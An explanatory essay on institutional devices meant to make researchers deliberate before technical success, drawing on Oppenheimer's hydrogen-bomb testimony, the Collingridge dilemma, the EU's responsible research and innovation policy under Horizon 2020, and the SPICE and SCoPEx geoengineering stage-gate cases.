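# Institutional devices meant to put deliberation before technical success: how they work and whether they change what researchers build

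## What these devices try to reverse, and how their effect can be judged

A deliberative device is a rule, body or procedure that requires people to consider the consequences of technical work before that work may start, continue, or be published or released. A familiar example is the ethics committee that must approve experiments on human subjects. Some research funders require projects to pass a checkpoint before the next phase, some scientific conferences require authors to discuss social consequences in their papers, and some AI companies publish limits they say they will not cross. The designers of these devices want to reverse a common order, in which researchers find out whether a thing works before they discuss whether anyone should have built it.

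J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb, knew from experience how technical success could come before deliberation. On 13 April 1954, he testified before a US Atomic Energy Commission board that was deciding whether he could keep his security clearance. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and you argue about what to do with it only after your technical success (reprinted in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, and he did not think anybody had opposed making it.

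Oppenheimer was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists he chaired that advised the Commission, recommended against an all-out effort to build one. The members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon. They objected, Oppenheimer testified, because "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed an exchange in which he agreed that the annex he had signed opposed the programme itself and not only a crash effort. President Truman rejected the committee's recommendation. The work then went badly until 1951, when a new design appeared that was, in Oppenheimer's words, "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He said the only problem left was the military, political and humane one of what to do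 with the bomb, and that the moral and political issues of 1949 never came up again in the committee's advice on the programme.

Oppenheimer's account needs some care as history. He was answering the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to say that a good design had ended his resistance. He also warned the board that some of his colleagues might not agree that better physics would have changed their advice. Fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, as well as the appeal of an elegant solution, encouraged support for the weapon.

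The famous phrase also leaves out that in 1949 the deliberation came first. Well-informed people considered the consequences before anyone knew how to build the weapon, and they reached a clear answer. But they could only advise, and their objections did not outlast the technical success, so early discussion is evidently not enough by itself.

### Why timing is the central design problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the reasoning. To avoid harm from a technology, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must still be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold together. While a technology is young, people can change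 it easily but know too little about its effects to say what to change, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could have changed its design and use fairly easily, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then change was hard. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, stresses that entrenchment is also political, because by the time the harm is clear, the technology has owners, workers and customers with an interest in keeping it.

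Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he advised keeping several technical options open and distrusted large, capital-intensive systems with long lead times. Croy reasonably objects that easy correction costs money, and that nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Choosing the most correctable path therefore requires some of the foresight that Collingridge said was missing.

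Croy also argues that most technologies lie somewhere between "too early to know" and "too late to change". Someone forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 had far more information than someone forecasting those of the petrol car in 1908. Parson reaches a similar view from the history of environmental regulation, arguing that even when a machine is entirely new, chemists may already understand how its fuel and waste behave. Prediction is least reliable when the mechanism of harm is unknown or when the harm depends on how people choose to use the technology.

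The dilemma is less severe than its strongest statement suggests, but it still affects much of how a deliberative device can work. Parson points out that at the research stage knowledge is at its weakest and control can be at its strongest. Researchers are few and know each other, many depend on public money, somebody reviews their proposals, and a funder can suspend a whole line of work. A committee that meets at that stage can stop almost anything but has little evidence on which to base the decision. Shortly before a product goes on sale, a committee has test results, but by then the product is finished, the budget is spent and the team expects to ship. Whoever designs a device has to schedule the review somewhere between these two stages or pay for several reviews.

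### The five parts of a device

A device has five parts: what triggers it, who deliberates, what question they must answer, what power they have, and when in the work they act. A hypothetical project illustrates them.

A university engineering group wants to build a radio sensor that detects a person's breathing through a wall. Rescue crews could use it to find survivors under rubble, but a stalker could also use it to detect someone inside a flat.

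- **Trigger.** The group's funder has a rule for any sensor that observes people without their knowledge, and the application falls under it.
- **Deliberators.** The funder convenes two radio engineers, a privacy lawyer, a fire officer and a member of a tenants' association.
- **Question.** Can the group make a sensor that works on rubble and fails on an occupied home?
- **Power.** The panel can withhold the second half of the grant.
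- **Point in the work.** The panel meets after the laboratory prototype first detects a breath, and before the group builds a portable version.

A fault in any one part can make the device fail. If applicants decide whether the rule covers them, a group that thinks of its sensor as rescue equipment may never report it. (Some AI developers use a test result as the trigger instead. They set a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which they have said they will add safeguards, restrict release or stop.) If all five panel members are radio engineers, they may not consider how a stalker could use the sensor. If the question is reduced to whether the group has a data protection plan, the group can satisfy the panel by writing one. If the panel can only advise, the group can ignore its advice. And if the panel meets after the group has published its circuit diagrams,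 anyone can build the sensor whatever the panel decides.

The hydrogen bomb shows how much deliberation depends on the question asked. In 1949 Enrico Fermi signed a statement that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". In June 1951 some of the same scientists, including Fermi, took up an engineering question at a meeting of leading weapons physicists at Princeton. Gordon Dean, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had called the meeting, and Oppenheimer presided. By Dean's account in Polenberg, he wanted the physicists to agree on priorities and give their views on whether a hydrogen bomb was possible and how to get one.

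### Four levels of effect

A device that works as designed may still change very little. Its effects fall into four levels, and evidence of an effect at one level is not evidence of an effect at another.

| Level of effect | Example from the sensor project | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The group adds a paragraph on surveillance to its paper | Drafts from before and after the review |
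| Procedures and safeguards | The group locks the prototype away, logs each use and tests it only on people who have agreed | The logs, and an inspection of the laboratory |
| Technical design | The engineers rebuild the antenna so that it works only in direct contact with debris | Design files, and a test of the new sensor against an ordinary wall |
| Whether the project happens | The group drops the portable sensor, or the panel withholds the money and the work ends | Funding records, and a search for the same work elsewhere |

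The levels require different amounts of work from the researchers, from an afternoon for a paragraph to what may be a year for a new antenna. But a higher level isn't necessarily a better outcome. Ending the sensor project could mean that more people die under rubble, and the redesign might be the best result available.

The last level is the easiest to leave out. Responsible innovation is an approach to research funding in which funders ask researchers to anticipate consequences, reflect on their purposes, involve outsiders and respond to what they learn. Genus and Stirling warn that it can narrow to deciding how to follow a path somebody has already chosen, with little attention to which path to choose. Such a programme could improve the safeguards in every project it funds without leading anyone to abandon a project.

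A device can also fail in a way that is harder to see from outside, through decoupling, which means that an organisation complies with a rule on paper but doesn't change its practice. If the funder's rule was supposed to make the sensor safer, and the group writes its paragraph but leaves the sensor unchanged, the group has decoupled. Environmental impact assessment and technology assessment were older attempts to study consequences in advance. Parson writes that they rarely informed collective decisions about risk as their founders had hoped, and that they moved on to easier questions or "degraded into largely procedural requirements". He attributes this largely to how the effects of innovation are distributed. The benefits are usually concrete, immediate and easy for someone to own, while the harms tend to be diffuse and delayed and to fall on everybody, so the people who want the project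 have a much clearer case.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Judging whether a device changed anything requires knowing what would have happened without it. There is seldom a comparison group to show this, because a funder or conference usually applies a new rule to everyone at once. Comparing the years before and after mixes the rule's effect with that of anything else that changed in the meantime.

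A good outcome does not show that a device worked, either. Before new particle accelerators opened at Brookhaven, on Long Island, and at CERN, near Geneva, a few experts thought that heavy-ion collisions might conceivably set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Others thought the idea absurd. Specialists assessed the risk, and the experiments went ahead without disaster. Parson allows two readings of this outcome. The assessors may have judged the risk well, or nobody may have known enough to judge it, in which case the assessment was a ritual and humanity was lucky.

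Where no comparison exists, investigators often ask the researchers themselves. Participants in an ethics programme may want to report that it improved them, and even honest people misremember. Oppenheimer had told the board that he had not given James Conant, a fellow member of the advisory committee, his views on the hydrogen bomb before the meeting of October 1949. Roger Robb, the board's lawyer, then read out a letter to Conant, dated eight days before that meeting, in which Oppenheimer discussed the weapon at length. Oppenheimer had written that it would be folly to oppose exploring it, but that he saw dangers in relying on it to save the country and the peace. He conceded that his earlier answer was wrong. Polenberg prints both the letter and the concession. Investigators who survey scientists can rarely check the answers against such a letter, so drafts, laboratory logs and design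 records are better evidence than recollections.

Comparing laboratories that volunteer with those that decline creates a different problem. Suppose twenty laboratories accept an offer to work with an ethicist, and twelve of them later change a design. Of twenty laboratories that declined, five do so. The difference of seven may overstate the ethicist's effect, because laboratories that welcome an ethicist probably worry more about consequences to begin with. If ten of them would have changed a design anyway, the ethicist accounts for only two. An experimenter can avoid this problem by taking only laboratories that volunteer and randomly choosing which of them get the ethicist. The result then holds for willing laboratories, but it is weak evidence about the ones that most need persuading.

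A device has its strongest effect when it leads researchers to drop a project before they propose it, but this effect is also the least likely to leave a record. A researcher who expects a refusal does not apply, and a team that abandons an idea in casual conversation does not file a report. For example, an institutional review board is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. If the board rejects one application in a thousand, its review may be a formality or applicants may have learned what not to submit, and the rejection rate alone cannot show which.

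Even when a refusal is on record, the work may still be done, either by somebody else or by the same people somewhere else. This is called displacement. If a funder turns down ten sensor projects and four of them find private money, the refusals prevented six, and the other four go ahead without the panel's involvement. Researchers can also stay where they are and change the work just enough to fall outside a rule's wording. Parson notes that researchers' advances easily outran clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

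Displacement was also the central uncertainty in the 1949 advice. The committee hoped that American restraint would make a Soviet hydrogen bomb less likely, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to try and no success to imitate. In 1954 Gordon Gray, the board's chairman, asked Oppenheimer whether he believed that the Soviet Union would not have pursued the weapon unless it knew that the United States was building one. Oppenheimer replied that he had thought so in 1949 but no longer had an opinion, because he did not know enough about what the Soviet side had been doing.

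## Responsible innovation as a condition of public research funding

Since about 2011, several public funders have tried to build responsible innovation into the way they award money. The European Union called it responsible research and innovation (RRI). The biggest attempt came in Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, which had a budget of nearly €80 billion. The European Commission declared RRI a "cross-cutting issue", so in principle it applied to everything from quantum computing to fisheries. Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues report in *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values* that by mid-2020 the Commission had put €1.88 billion into more than 1,100 projects related to some part of RRI.

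### Four dimensions, one of which changes the work

*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) sets out the best-known version of the idea, which has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. The three researchers developed it partly alongside SPICE, a publicly funded British geoengineering project. The hypothetical sensor that detects breathing through a wall can illustrate all four dimensions.

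Anticipation means thinking through the work's possible effects, including unintended ones. It doesn't require a correct forecast, which the Collingridge dilemma would often make impossible. The sensor group would sketch several plausible futures, such as one in which only fire brigades own the device and one in which anybody can buy it for the price of a phone.

Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own purposes and assumptions. For example, engineers developing a sensor would ask why they pictured a rescue worker as the user, and whether they know how the sensor behaves in an occupied building or have only tested it on rubble.

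Inclusion means bringing people from outside the team into the discussion, among them people who might suffer the harm. For the sensor, these could be tenants or a charity that works with stalking victims.

Responsiveness means that the team changes the direction, pace or design of the project because of what it has learned. In the sensor example, the team would redesign the antenna or end the project.

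A research group can do the first three thoroughly, writing scenarios, discussing its assumptions and holding a workshop with tenants, and still build exactly what it planned. Only the fourth, responsiveness, by definition affects the project's design or whether it goes ahead. It is also the most demanding. A team needs unspent money and permission to depart from the plan its funder approved, and if the team is unwilling, someone else needs the authority to insist. A grant that pays for a list of results fixed at the start gives researchers little room to respond.

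The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, adopted the framework as policy in 2014. The British version, AREA (anticipate, reflect, engage and act), replaces four abstract nouns with actions that applicants can describe, with "act" replacing responsiveness. This gives applicants a procedure but does not by itself give reviewers a standard for rejecting a proposal. In *An unfinished journey?*, Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021) describe the uptake of responsible innovation in the UK as uneven, which they attribute partly to university incentives that reward other behaviour.

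### How the European version became a list of keys

On 16 May 2011 the European Commission brought academics and science policy officials to Brussels for a two-day workshop on "responsible research and innovation" (RRI), a phrase that few if any of them had heard. A senior Commission official opened the meeting by asking them to help define it. Less than a year later the research commissioner, Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, presented RRI as a concept that would run through the whole of Horizon 2020.

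The Commission had several motives for this. After mad cow disease and the fight over genetically modified crops, it worried that citizens distrusted science. It also thought European competitiveness depended on public acceptance of new technology. Some officials also believed that early reflection and public involvement were right in themselves.

These motives imply different policies. *SUPER MoRRI Final Report* (Lindner, Woolley and colleagues, 2024) separates three justifications for RRI. In the first, science is a runaway train and RRI might supply the switches and brakes. In the second, the train is heading the right way, but distrustful citizens are standing on the track, and RRI is a way to calm them down. The third treats RRI as a means of improving collaboration between researchers and everyone else. Only a funder who holds the first view has a strong reason to want some projects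 halted, so a policy that all three camps could support was always likely to be vague about stopping them.

In 2011 René von Schomberg, a Commission official, circulated a definition of responsible innovation as a process in which innovators and other members of society "become mutually responsive to each other" about whether an innovation is acceptable, sustainable and desirable. Horizon 2020 instead put into practice six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics and governance.

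Von Schomberg, Owen and Macnaghten later explained that the Commission adopted the keys because they matched lines of work already in its earlier Science in Society programme, which gave continuity to that programme and its staff. Officials soon dropped governance, leaving five of the six keys, because they found it too hard to implement. In 2013 the Commission had set out four options for RRI, from business as usual to a legally binding initiative, and chose the second, "improved business as usual".

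All three writers helped found RRI and regret what happened to it, so they are not neutral. They concede that researchers could understand the keys, that officials could measure them, and that unequal treatment of women in science was worth tackling anyway. But the keys are topics, while the four dimensions describe a way of steering a project. The sensor group could recruit a balanced team, publish in open journals, complete its ethics forms and give talks in schools, and still build a device that works through a bedroom wall.

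### From strategy to scoring

A European funding policy passes through several documents before it affects a laboratory. Officials set the aims in a regulation and a strategy, then write a work programme covering about two years and calls for proposals on particular topics. Evaluators score the proposals against set criteria. Applicants competing for money have the most reason to care about this scoring.

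NewHoRRIzon, a research consortium that Horizon 2020 itself funded, followed RRI down this chain. Novitzky and colleagues reported the results in 2020. The researchers divided the programme into 19 subthemes and worked in three stages:

1. They read documents at every level, from policy texts to calls, proposal templates and evaluations, and looked for the six keys.
2. They interviewed 257 people from seven groups with a stake in the programme.
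3. They used text-mining software on the stated objectives of 13,644 projects, with 10 to 12 keywords for each key, and gave every project a score for each one.

They then wrote a report on each subtheme and judged how far the policy had penetrated.

RRI was present in the strategy documents, less present in the funding calls, and largely absent from the evaluation criteria. Novitzky and colleagues concluded that applicants had little consistent incentive to treat it as relevant. They also found that people mostly used the term without understanding its definition, or as an "empty signifier". They cite an earlier survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 funding, the vast majority of whom did not know the concept.

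The weakest part of this design is the keyword count, which measures wording. A project can mention ethics without doing anything about it, and a careful team may never use any of the listed words. The study also captured an unfinished programme at a single point in time, as its authors acknowledge, so it cannot establish causes. The finding about evaluation criteria is more reliable because it depends on whether the criteria mention the keys, not on interpreting what researchers meant.

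*Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020* (Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues, 2022) looks more closely at eight of the 19 parts, using policy documents and 112 of the project's interviews. The table gives the paper's assessment of how far RRI was implemented in each.

| Part of Horizon 2020 | Budget (€ billion) | How far RRI reached |
|---|---|---|
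| European Research Council (basic research) | 13.0 | Absent at every level |
| Industrial technologies | 13.0 | Some aspects in projects only |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (training and mobility of researchers) | 6.1 | Programme, calls and projects, but not evaluation criteria |
| Food and bioeconomy | 3.7 | Every level, including evaluation criteria |
| Climate and environment | 3.0 | Programme, calls and projects, but not evaluation criteria |
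| Security | 1.7 | Programme, calls and projects, but not evaluation criteria |
| Euratom (nuclear research, 2014–2018) | 1.6 | Absent at every level |
| Widening participation (support for countries with weaker research systems) | 0.9 | Programme text only |

These eight parts total about €43 billion. On this reading, RRI affected how proposals were scored in one part worth €3.7 billion, or about 9% of the total. Tabarés and colleagues are not quite consistent, since their conclusion says that the climate and environment part also implemented RRI at all levels. Including that part would raise the share to about 16%.

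The interviews help explain why it mattered that RRI was not scored. Some coaches of applicants to the European Research Council, whose sole criterion is scientific excellence, thought RRI diluted that principle. One interviewee complained that it took up space applicants needed to show how excellent their research was. The complaint is rational under those rules, because a paragraph about surveillance adds nothing to the score and takes space from one that might.

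The Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme told its evaluators not to consider ethical issues, which a separate ethics board handled. Applicants took this to mean that they only had to "fill in the boxes" of an ethics table. In security research, projects described public authorities, practitioners and industry representatives as "citizens". Some projects had a team dedicated to responsible research, but one interviewee wondered how much its members interacted with everyone else.

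There were more encouraging cases in climate and environment, where some project reviews praised the use of RRI. One interviewee said this had prompted project partners to involve more groups in later proposals. This is one person's account, but it describes a change in procedure, not only in wording. It also fits the rest of the evidence, in which researchers responded when someone judging their work cared about RRI.

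### What the Commission's monitors measured

The Commission also paid for two successive projects to measure RRI across Europe. The first, MoRRI, ran from 2014 to 2018. *Monitoring the evolution and benefits of responsible research and innovation in Europe* (Peter, Maier and colleagues, 2018) reports that the project began with at least 36 indicators for the six keys. The researchers statistically analysed how these related to one another and identified 11 underlying dimensions, for which 25 of the indicators were particularly strong. They then grouped EU countries with similar profiles into four clusters.

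Such profiles are hard to interpret. Peter and colleagues found that a group of eight countries, including Bulgaria, Poland and Latvia, scored particularly well on the position of women in science but considerably lower than the other groups on policies to improve it. They suggest that institutions without much of a problem may have seen little need to act. A country can therefore score badly on responsible activity because it already has the outcome the activity is meant to produce.

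MoRRI also studied benefits, largely by asking researchers what benefits they perceived. Two scientific benefits stood out: greater visibility among colleagues and the "emergence of new research topics". The second is the closest thing to a measure of research choice in the project's published summary, but it is still a perception, and researchers may add new topics without dropping old ones. Peter and colleagues recommended that later monitoring move beyond perceptions and attribute observable benefits to particular activities.

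They also found that researchers practised RRI more if they had EU funding or if their institutions supported it, for example with dedicated staff or money for public engagement. Either result could come from self-selection, as with the laboratories that volunteer to work with an ethicist, rather than from the support or funding.

The successor project, SUPER MoRRI, which ran from 2019 to 2023, abandoned MoRRI's national indicators and focused on organisations and individuals instead. By then the Commission had written the old indicators into its funding calls, so dozens of other projects still had to choose from them.

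Lindner and colleagues surveyed 4,180 researchers at 277 organisations in 45 countries about activities, motives, benefits and barriers in public engagement, open science, gender equality and ethics. About two thirds had interacted with each of the listed types of non-academic partner in at least a few of their projects over the previous three years. This figure measures contact, so it doesn't show whether a partner ever talked a researcher out of something.

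A separate study examined the policies of 122 research organisations. It found that 86% had what the team called hard support and incentives for research ethics and integrity, such as rules on ethical approval or training, while 48% had them for public engagement. These figures describe the organisations' rules, which may not reflect practice. Drawing on the project's own case studies, Lindner and colleagues report that an organisation's structures can become decoupled from what its researchers do.

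None of these headline measures counts projects that a team redesigned, redirected or dropped after deliberation. Lindner and colleagues defend modest ambitions by arguing that research systems have so many actors and such long delays that nobody can definitively attribute a large social impact to one intervention. That seems right for a question such as whether RRI made European science more trustworthy, but it is a weaker reason for not asking whether a consultation led a team to cancel an experiment. A funder could often find that out by comparing the original work plan with the final report and asking about the differences.

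### A weak idea or an untried one?

Critics have called RRI an empty signifier, old wine in new bottles and a passing policy fad. Its inventors, Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, acknowledged its vagueness in their 2013 book chapter *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, writing that the term "lacks definition and clarity, both in concept and practice".

A second complaint is that RRI ran alongside the technical work but did not become part of it. Owen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that in information technology, the Commission funded "sister projects" that accompanied the main research consortia and studied responsibility as a separate subject. These projects did not create a self-sustaining culture of RRI.

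The most serious objection is that responsible innovation conflicts with the purpose of research funding. Lindner and colleagues argue that the idea that Europe lags behind its competitors and must catch up has dominated European research policy since the 1960s. Growth and competitiveness remained the main aims even after officials added climate change and other social problems to the list. A funder with those aims will tend to treat a delayed or abandoned project as a loss. Tabarés and colleagues found the same conflict in their interviews, especially in industrial technologies, where business priorities weakened people's sense of responsibility, and at the European Research Council, where scientists defended their autonomy.

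Defenders reply that nobody ever applied the policy properly. Novitzky and colleagues complain that when this kind of integration fails, people tend to blame the principle rather than the implementation. The NewHoRRIzon team proposed concrete remedies in the Institute for Advanced Studies' 2020 policy brief, *The EU promotes responsible research and innovation in principle*. Every proposal would carry a supplement on responsibility and include specific tasks with a budget. Evaluators would score RRI or have an RRI expert on the panel. The team, which the Commission had commissioned to advance RRI, also proposed a new centre to promote it.

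The defenders are right that most of Horizon 2020 never tested the idea, because proposals earned no points for RRI. Food and bioeconomy research offers a partial test, because its evaluation criteria did include RRI, and the results were mixed. That part of the programme encouraged projects to bring farmers, companies and other groups into the research, and interviewees valued this. On ethics, however, they told Tabarés and colleagues that compliance usually came down to data management plans, consent forms and a privacy policy. Larger questions, such as who should have access to the genetic resources of modified plants, or how to treat animals, got less attention. Tabarés and colleagues also describe what happened there as "de facto RRI", meaning habits of responsibility that people in the field already had, more than the Commission's version of it. So scoring looks necessary, but the one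 clear case suggests that it isn't enough to move researchers from paperwork to harder questions about their aims.

Bad implementation doesn't fully explain the conflict with excellence and growth either. The people who ran each part of the programme had considerable freedom over what to include. According to the Institute for Advanced Studies, the general rules for 2018 to 2020 added some language about stakeholders' knowledge to the definition of excellence, but those running individual parts could remove it and often seemed to do so. If administrators keep dropping a requirement when they have the choice, they probably see it as competing with their main job. A stronger mandate might have overcome that resistance, but the Commission had considered and rejected a legally binding version in 2013.

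### What remains in Europe and the UK

Political support for RRI in Brussels began to weaken while Horizon 2020 was still running. Von Schomberg left the responsible department in 2012, and others soon followed. In 2015 a new research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, introduced a different slogan, "Open Innovation, Open Science, Open to the World". The Commission dissolved and reorganised the unit in charge of RRI in 2019. It then merged the dedicated funding programme, which had €462 million under Horizon 2020, into another part of the successor programme, Horizon Europe. By early 2024 Lindner and colleagues described projects still implementing RRI as working on a "policy obsolete" concept. They had also stopped using RRI as the main heading of their public data portal, and organised it under open science, gender equality, public engagement, and research ethics and integrity.

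The term has lasted better among national funders. The Research Council of Norway, for instance, made RRI a funded part of its Digital Life programme, and Lindner and colleagues found the term more prominent at national level than in EU policy. Owen and colleagues assessed the UK in 2021 and concluded that the principles had taken hold in some places but not in others.

Horizon Europe runs until the end of 2027, so its rules still govern EU research grants in 2026. Its legal text keeps RRI as an objective and calls for citizens to help design "responsible research and innovation agendas and contents". But Owen and colleagues noted at the start of the programme that RRI was far less visible than before. Open science, which is related to RRI, gained the place in proposal evaluation that RRI had lacked. It is now part of the excellence criterion, so applicants must explain how they will share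 their results and data, and evaluators assess the answer. Evaluators can also consider how a project involves citizens and users.

Owen and colleagues hope that more openness will lead to more discussion of where research is heading. It could, particularly where citizens join a project early. But openness can also conflict with caution. In his account of open science, Von Schomberg calls for sharing knowledge and data "as early as possible in the research process". For the sensor group, that might mean releasing the circuit diagrams before anyone had decided whether to build the portable version.

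## Stage gates that can halt a project: two stratospheric experiments

Most Horizon 2020 projects could ignore responsible innovation without losing any money. A stage gate, by contrast, is a fixed point at which a project must meet set criteria to get the money or permission for its next phase.

Manufacturers use stage gates to avoid wasting money on bad products. A company designing a new pump might pay first for drawings, then for a prototype, then for a production line. Before each stage, managers check whether the pump works, what it will cost and whether anyone will buy it, and they can stop the project. Each stage usually costs more than the one before, so stopping early loses little money. A presentation published by the US National Academies applies the same scheme to research, with three gates set against investment over time.

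A gate becomes a deliberative device when its criteria include social questions, such as whether a team has understood what the public thinks of its work. Managers can test a pump by running it, but no such test exists for a team's understanding of the public, so a panel that includes people who aren't engineers has to judge it.

### The SPICE gate

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space. The most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. In 2010 three British research councils funded SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a £1.6 million project led by Matthew Watson, an Earth scientist at the University of Bristol. Its engineers imagined a balloon holding up a 20 km pipe that would carry the particles.

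SPICE was mostly laboratory work and computer modelling, according to Parkhill and Pidgeon's report on public engagement with the project, but it also included one outdoor test. The team planned to tether a balloon 1 km up and study how the wind affected it while pumping water through a hose at 100 kg an hour, according to The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project*. The test would have released about 150 litres of water in total.

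The stage gate came after the funders had chosen SPICE at a "sandpit", a five-day workshop where researchers who may never have met devise projects and compete for money. In *The EPSRC’s Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016), one of the interviewees, an academic who took part in the sandpit, says that ethics came up at the start, got lost, and returned "right at the final hurdle, when they realised what they'd funded". The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main funder, then decided that the balloon test would need separate approval.

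Richard Owen, one of the three researchers behind the four dimensions of responsible innovation, wrote the criteria. Another of the three, the sociologist Phil Macnaghten, chaired the panel. Its other members were the sociologist Brian Wynne, the atmospheric scientist Gordon McFiggans, the aerospace engineer Guglielmo Aglietti and Duncan McLaren, who had run Friends of the Earth Scotland. The panel interviewed the SPICE team on 15 June 2011. The table gives its verdict on the five criteria. The Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that promotes responsible innovation, lists these criteria in its summary of the 2013 framework paper.

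| Criterion | Panel's judgement |
|---|---|
| The team has identified and managed the risks, and they are acceptable | Met |
| The test complies with relevant regulations | Met |
| The team communicates the nature and purpose of the project clearly | More work needed |
| The team has described applications and impacts, and has a way to review them | More work needed |
| The team has ways to find out what the public and interested groups think | More work needed |

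The panel called the overall result "pass pending". One member told Murphy and colleagues that the panel and EPSRC had apparently agreed that failing one criterion meant failing overall, and that this created some pressure to choose "pass pending" over "fail". The strict rule therefore seems to have made the panel more lenient. The same member thought the scientists took the verdict to mean "we've passed, we've just got to produce these bits of paperwork", when the panel meant that it would still judge whether the new material was adequate.

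The next day Watson wrote on his blog that SPICE had passed, pending some further work. On 14 September the universities of Bristol and Cambridge and one of the funders, the Natural Environment Research Council, announced that the test should take place within months. They cited the gate as evidence that they were acting responsibly, although the project had not yet passed it.

Another panel member had a more basic worry. He had come to review geoengineering but was reviewing a balloon test. He told Murphy and colleagues that the test would show nothing about whether geoengineering was feasible, "let alone acceptable". The National Academies presentation says the event could be described as a balloon spraying water over Cambridgeshire or as the UK's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. The first two criteria mostly concern the balloon, and the team met them easily, but the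 other three make sense only if the test is a step towards something bigger.

### Why the balloon never flew

EPSRC postponed the test on 29 September 2011, on the panel's advice, "to allow time for more engagement with stakeholders", as Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* reported. The panel never met again. Watson called off the test in May 2012. (Murphy and colleagues give 17 October 2012, the date of an EPSRC notice, but Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012) had carried Nature's report of the cancellation in May.)

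The effect of the stage gate is hard to separate from that of the protest. On 31 August the Guardian published articles raising concerns about the test, and on 26 September an international coalition of campaign groups wrote to Chris Huhne, the British climate secretary. According to Geoengineering Monitor's *SPICE put on ice*, the groups claimed that the test broke a decision under the UN biodiversity convention and would undermine Britain in climate negotiations. The first claim looks weak because the decision concerned large-scale tests.

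The panel had asked for better public engagement in June, before the protest. But the project partners announced the test in mid-September, and EPSRC stopped it three days after the letter. The protest probably made EPSRC enforce that condition, which the team might otherwise have met with paperwork.

The SPICE team also learned that one of its members had already patented a technology similar to the balloon. According to the Fondazione Bassetti's summary, somebody noticed this while preparing a presentation, so the stage gate did not uncover it. None of the gate's five criteria covered who might profit from the work.

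Scientific American's *Canceled* reported that Watson also blamed the lack of rules for geoengineering experiments. Yet the panel had found that SPICE met the second criterion, compliance with relevant regulations. A team can easily comply when hardly any rules exist, and the criterion, as worded, doesn't count their absence as a problem.

Accounts differ on who stopped the test. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten stress that the team made the decision itself, and they take this as evidence that their approach "materially" influenced the project. Two of the three had designed or run the gate, so they were partly judging their own work. Watson told Physics World, in *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, that EPSRC had not let the test through the gate and "it's their money". The two accounts are compatible, because the gate delayed the test for months without ever producing a refusal, and the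 team eventually gave up.

The decision removed one activity from SPICE, but most of the research continued in the laboratory and on computers.

### Harvard's committee and the flight in Sweden

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have been the first outdoor experiment in stratospheric aerosol injection. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, the Harvard professors Frank Keutsch and David Keith wanted to release a small amount of particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how they behaved in the plume.

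In 2019, Harvard set up an external committee to advise its vice provost for research and the team on "if and under what conditions" the experiment could proceed, according to DSG's *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report* page. (DSG is an American non-profit that works on solar geoengineering governance.) Unlike EPSRC in the SPICE case, the committee did not control any money.

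The team first wanted to test the balloon platform, without releasing particles, in June 2021. The Swedish Space Corporation would launch it from Kiruna, in northern Sweden. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents organisations of the Indigenous Sámi people in four countries, and three Swedish environmental groups asked the committee to stop the flight. They objected that nobody had consulted the Sámi or the Swedish authorities before arranging it. They also opposed the technique as dangerous and a distraction from cutting emissions.

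The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. The committee recommended suspending any equipment tests in Sweden until it could make a final recommendation based on public engagement there, including with Indigenous people. The research team said on the Keutsch Group website that it fully supported the suspension.

No flight followed. According to the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024), the team told the committee in late 2023 that it intended to suspend the project. The committee closed on 18 March 2024. Its final report set out how to review such an experiment, covering engineering safety, finances, law, scientific merit and public engagement. About ten years after the project was conceived, Harvard announced that Keutsch was "no longer pursuing the experiment".

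Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, attributes the failure of the field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. The ETC Group (2024), a campaign organisation that had opposed SCoPEx from the start, called the ending a victory for civil society and Indigenous groups. The evidence for 2021 supports both accounts, because the Swedish flight stopped soon after the objections, but the evidence for 2024 is weaker. Keutsch may have given up because of the opposition, the long review or a change in his own plans, and Harvard's short statement doesn't settle which.

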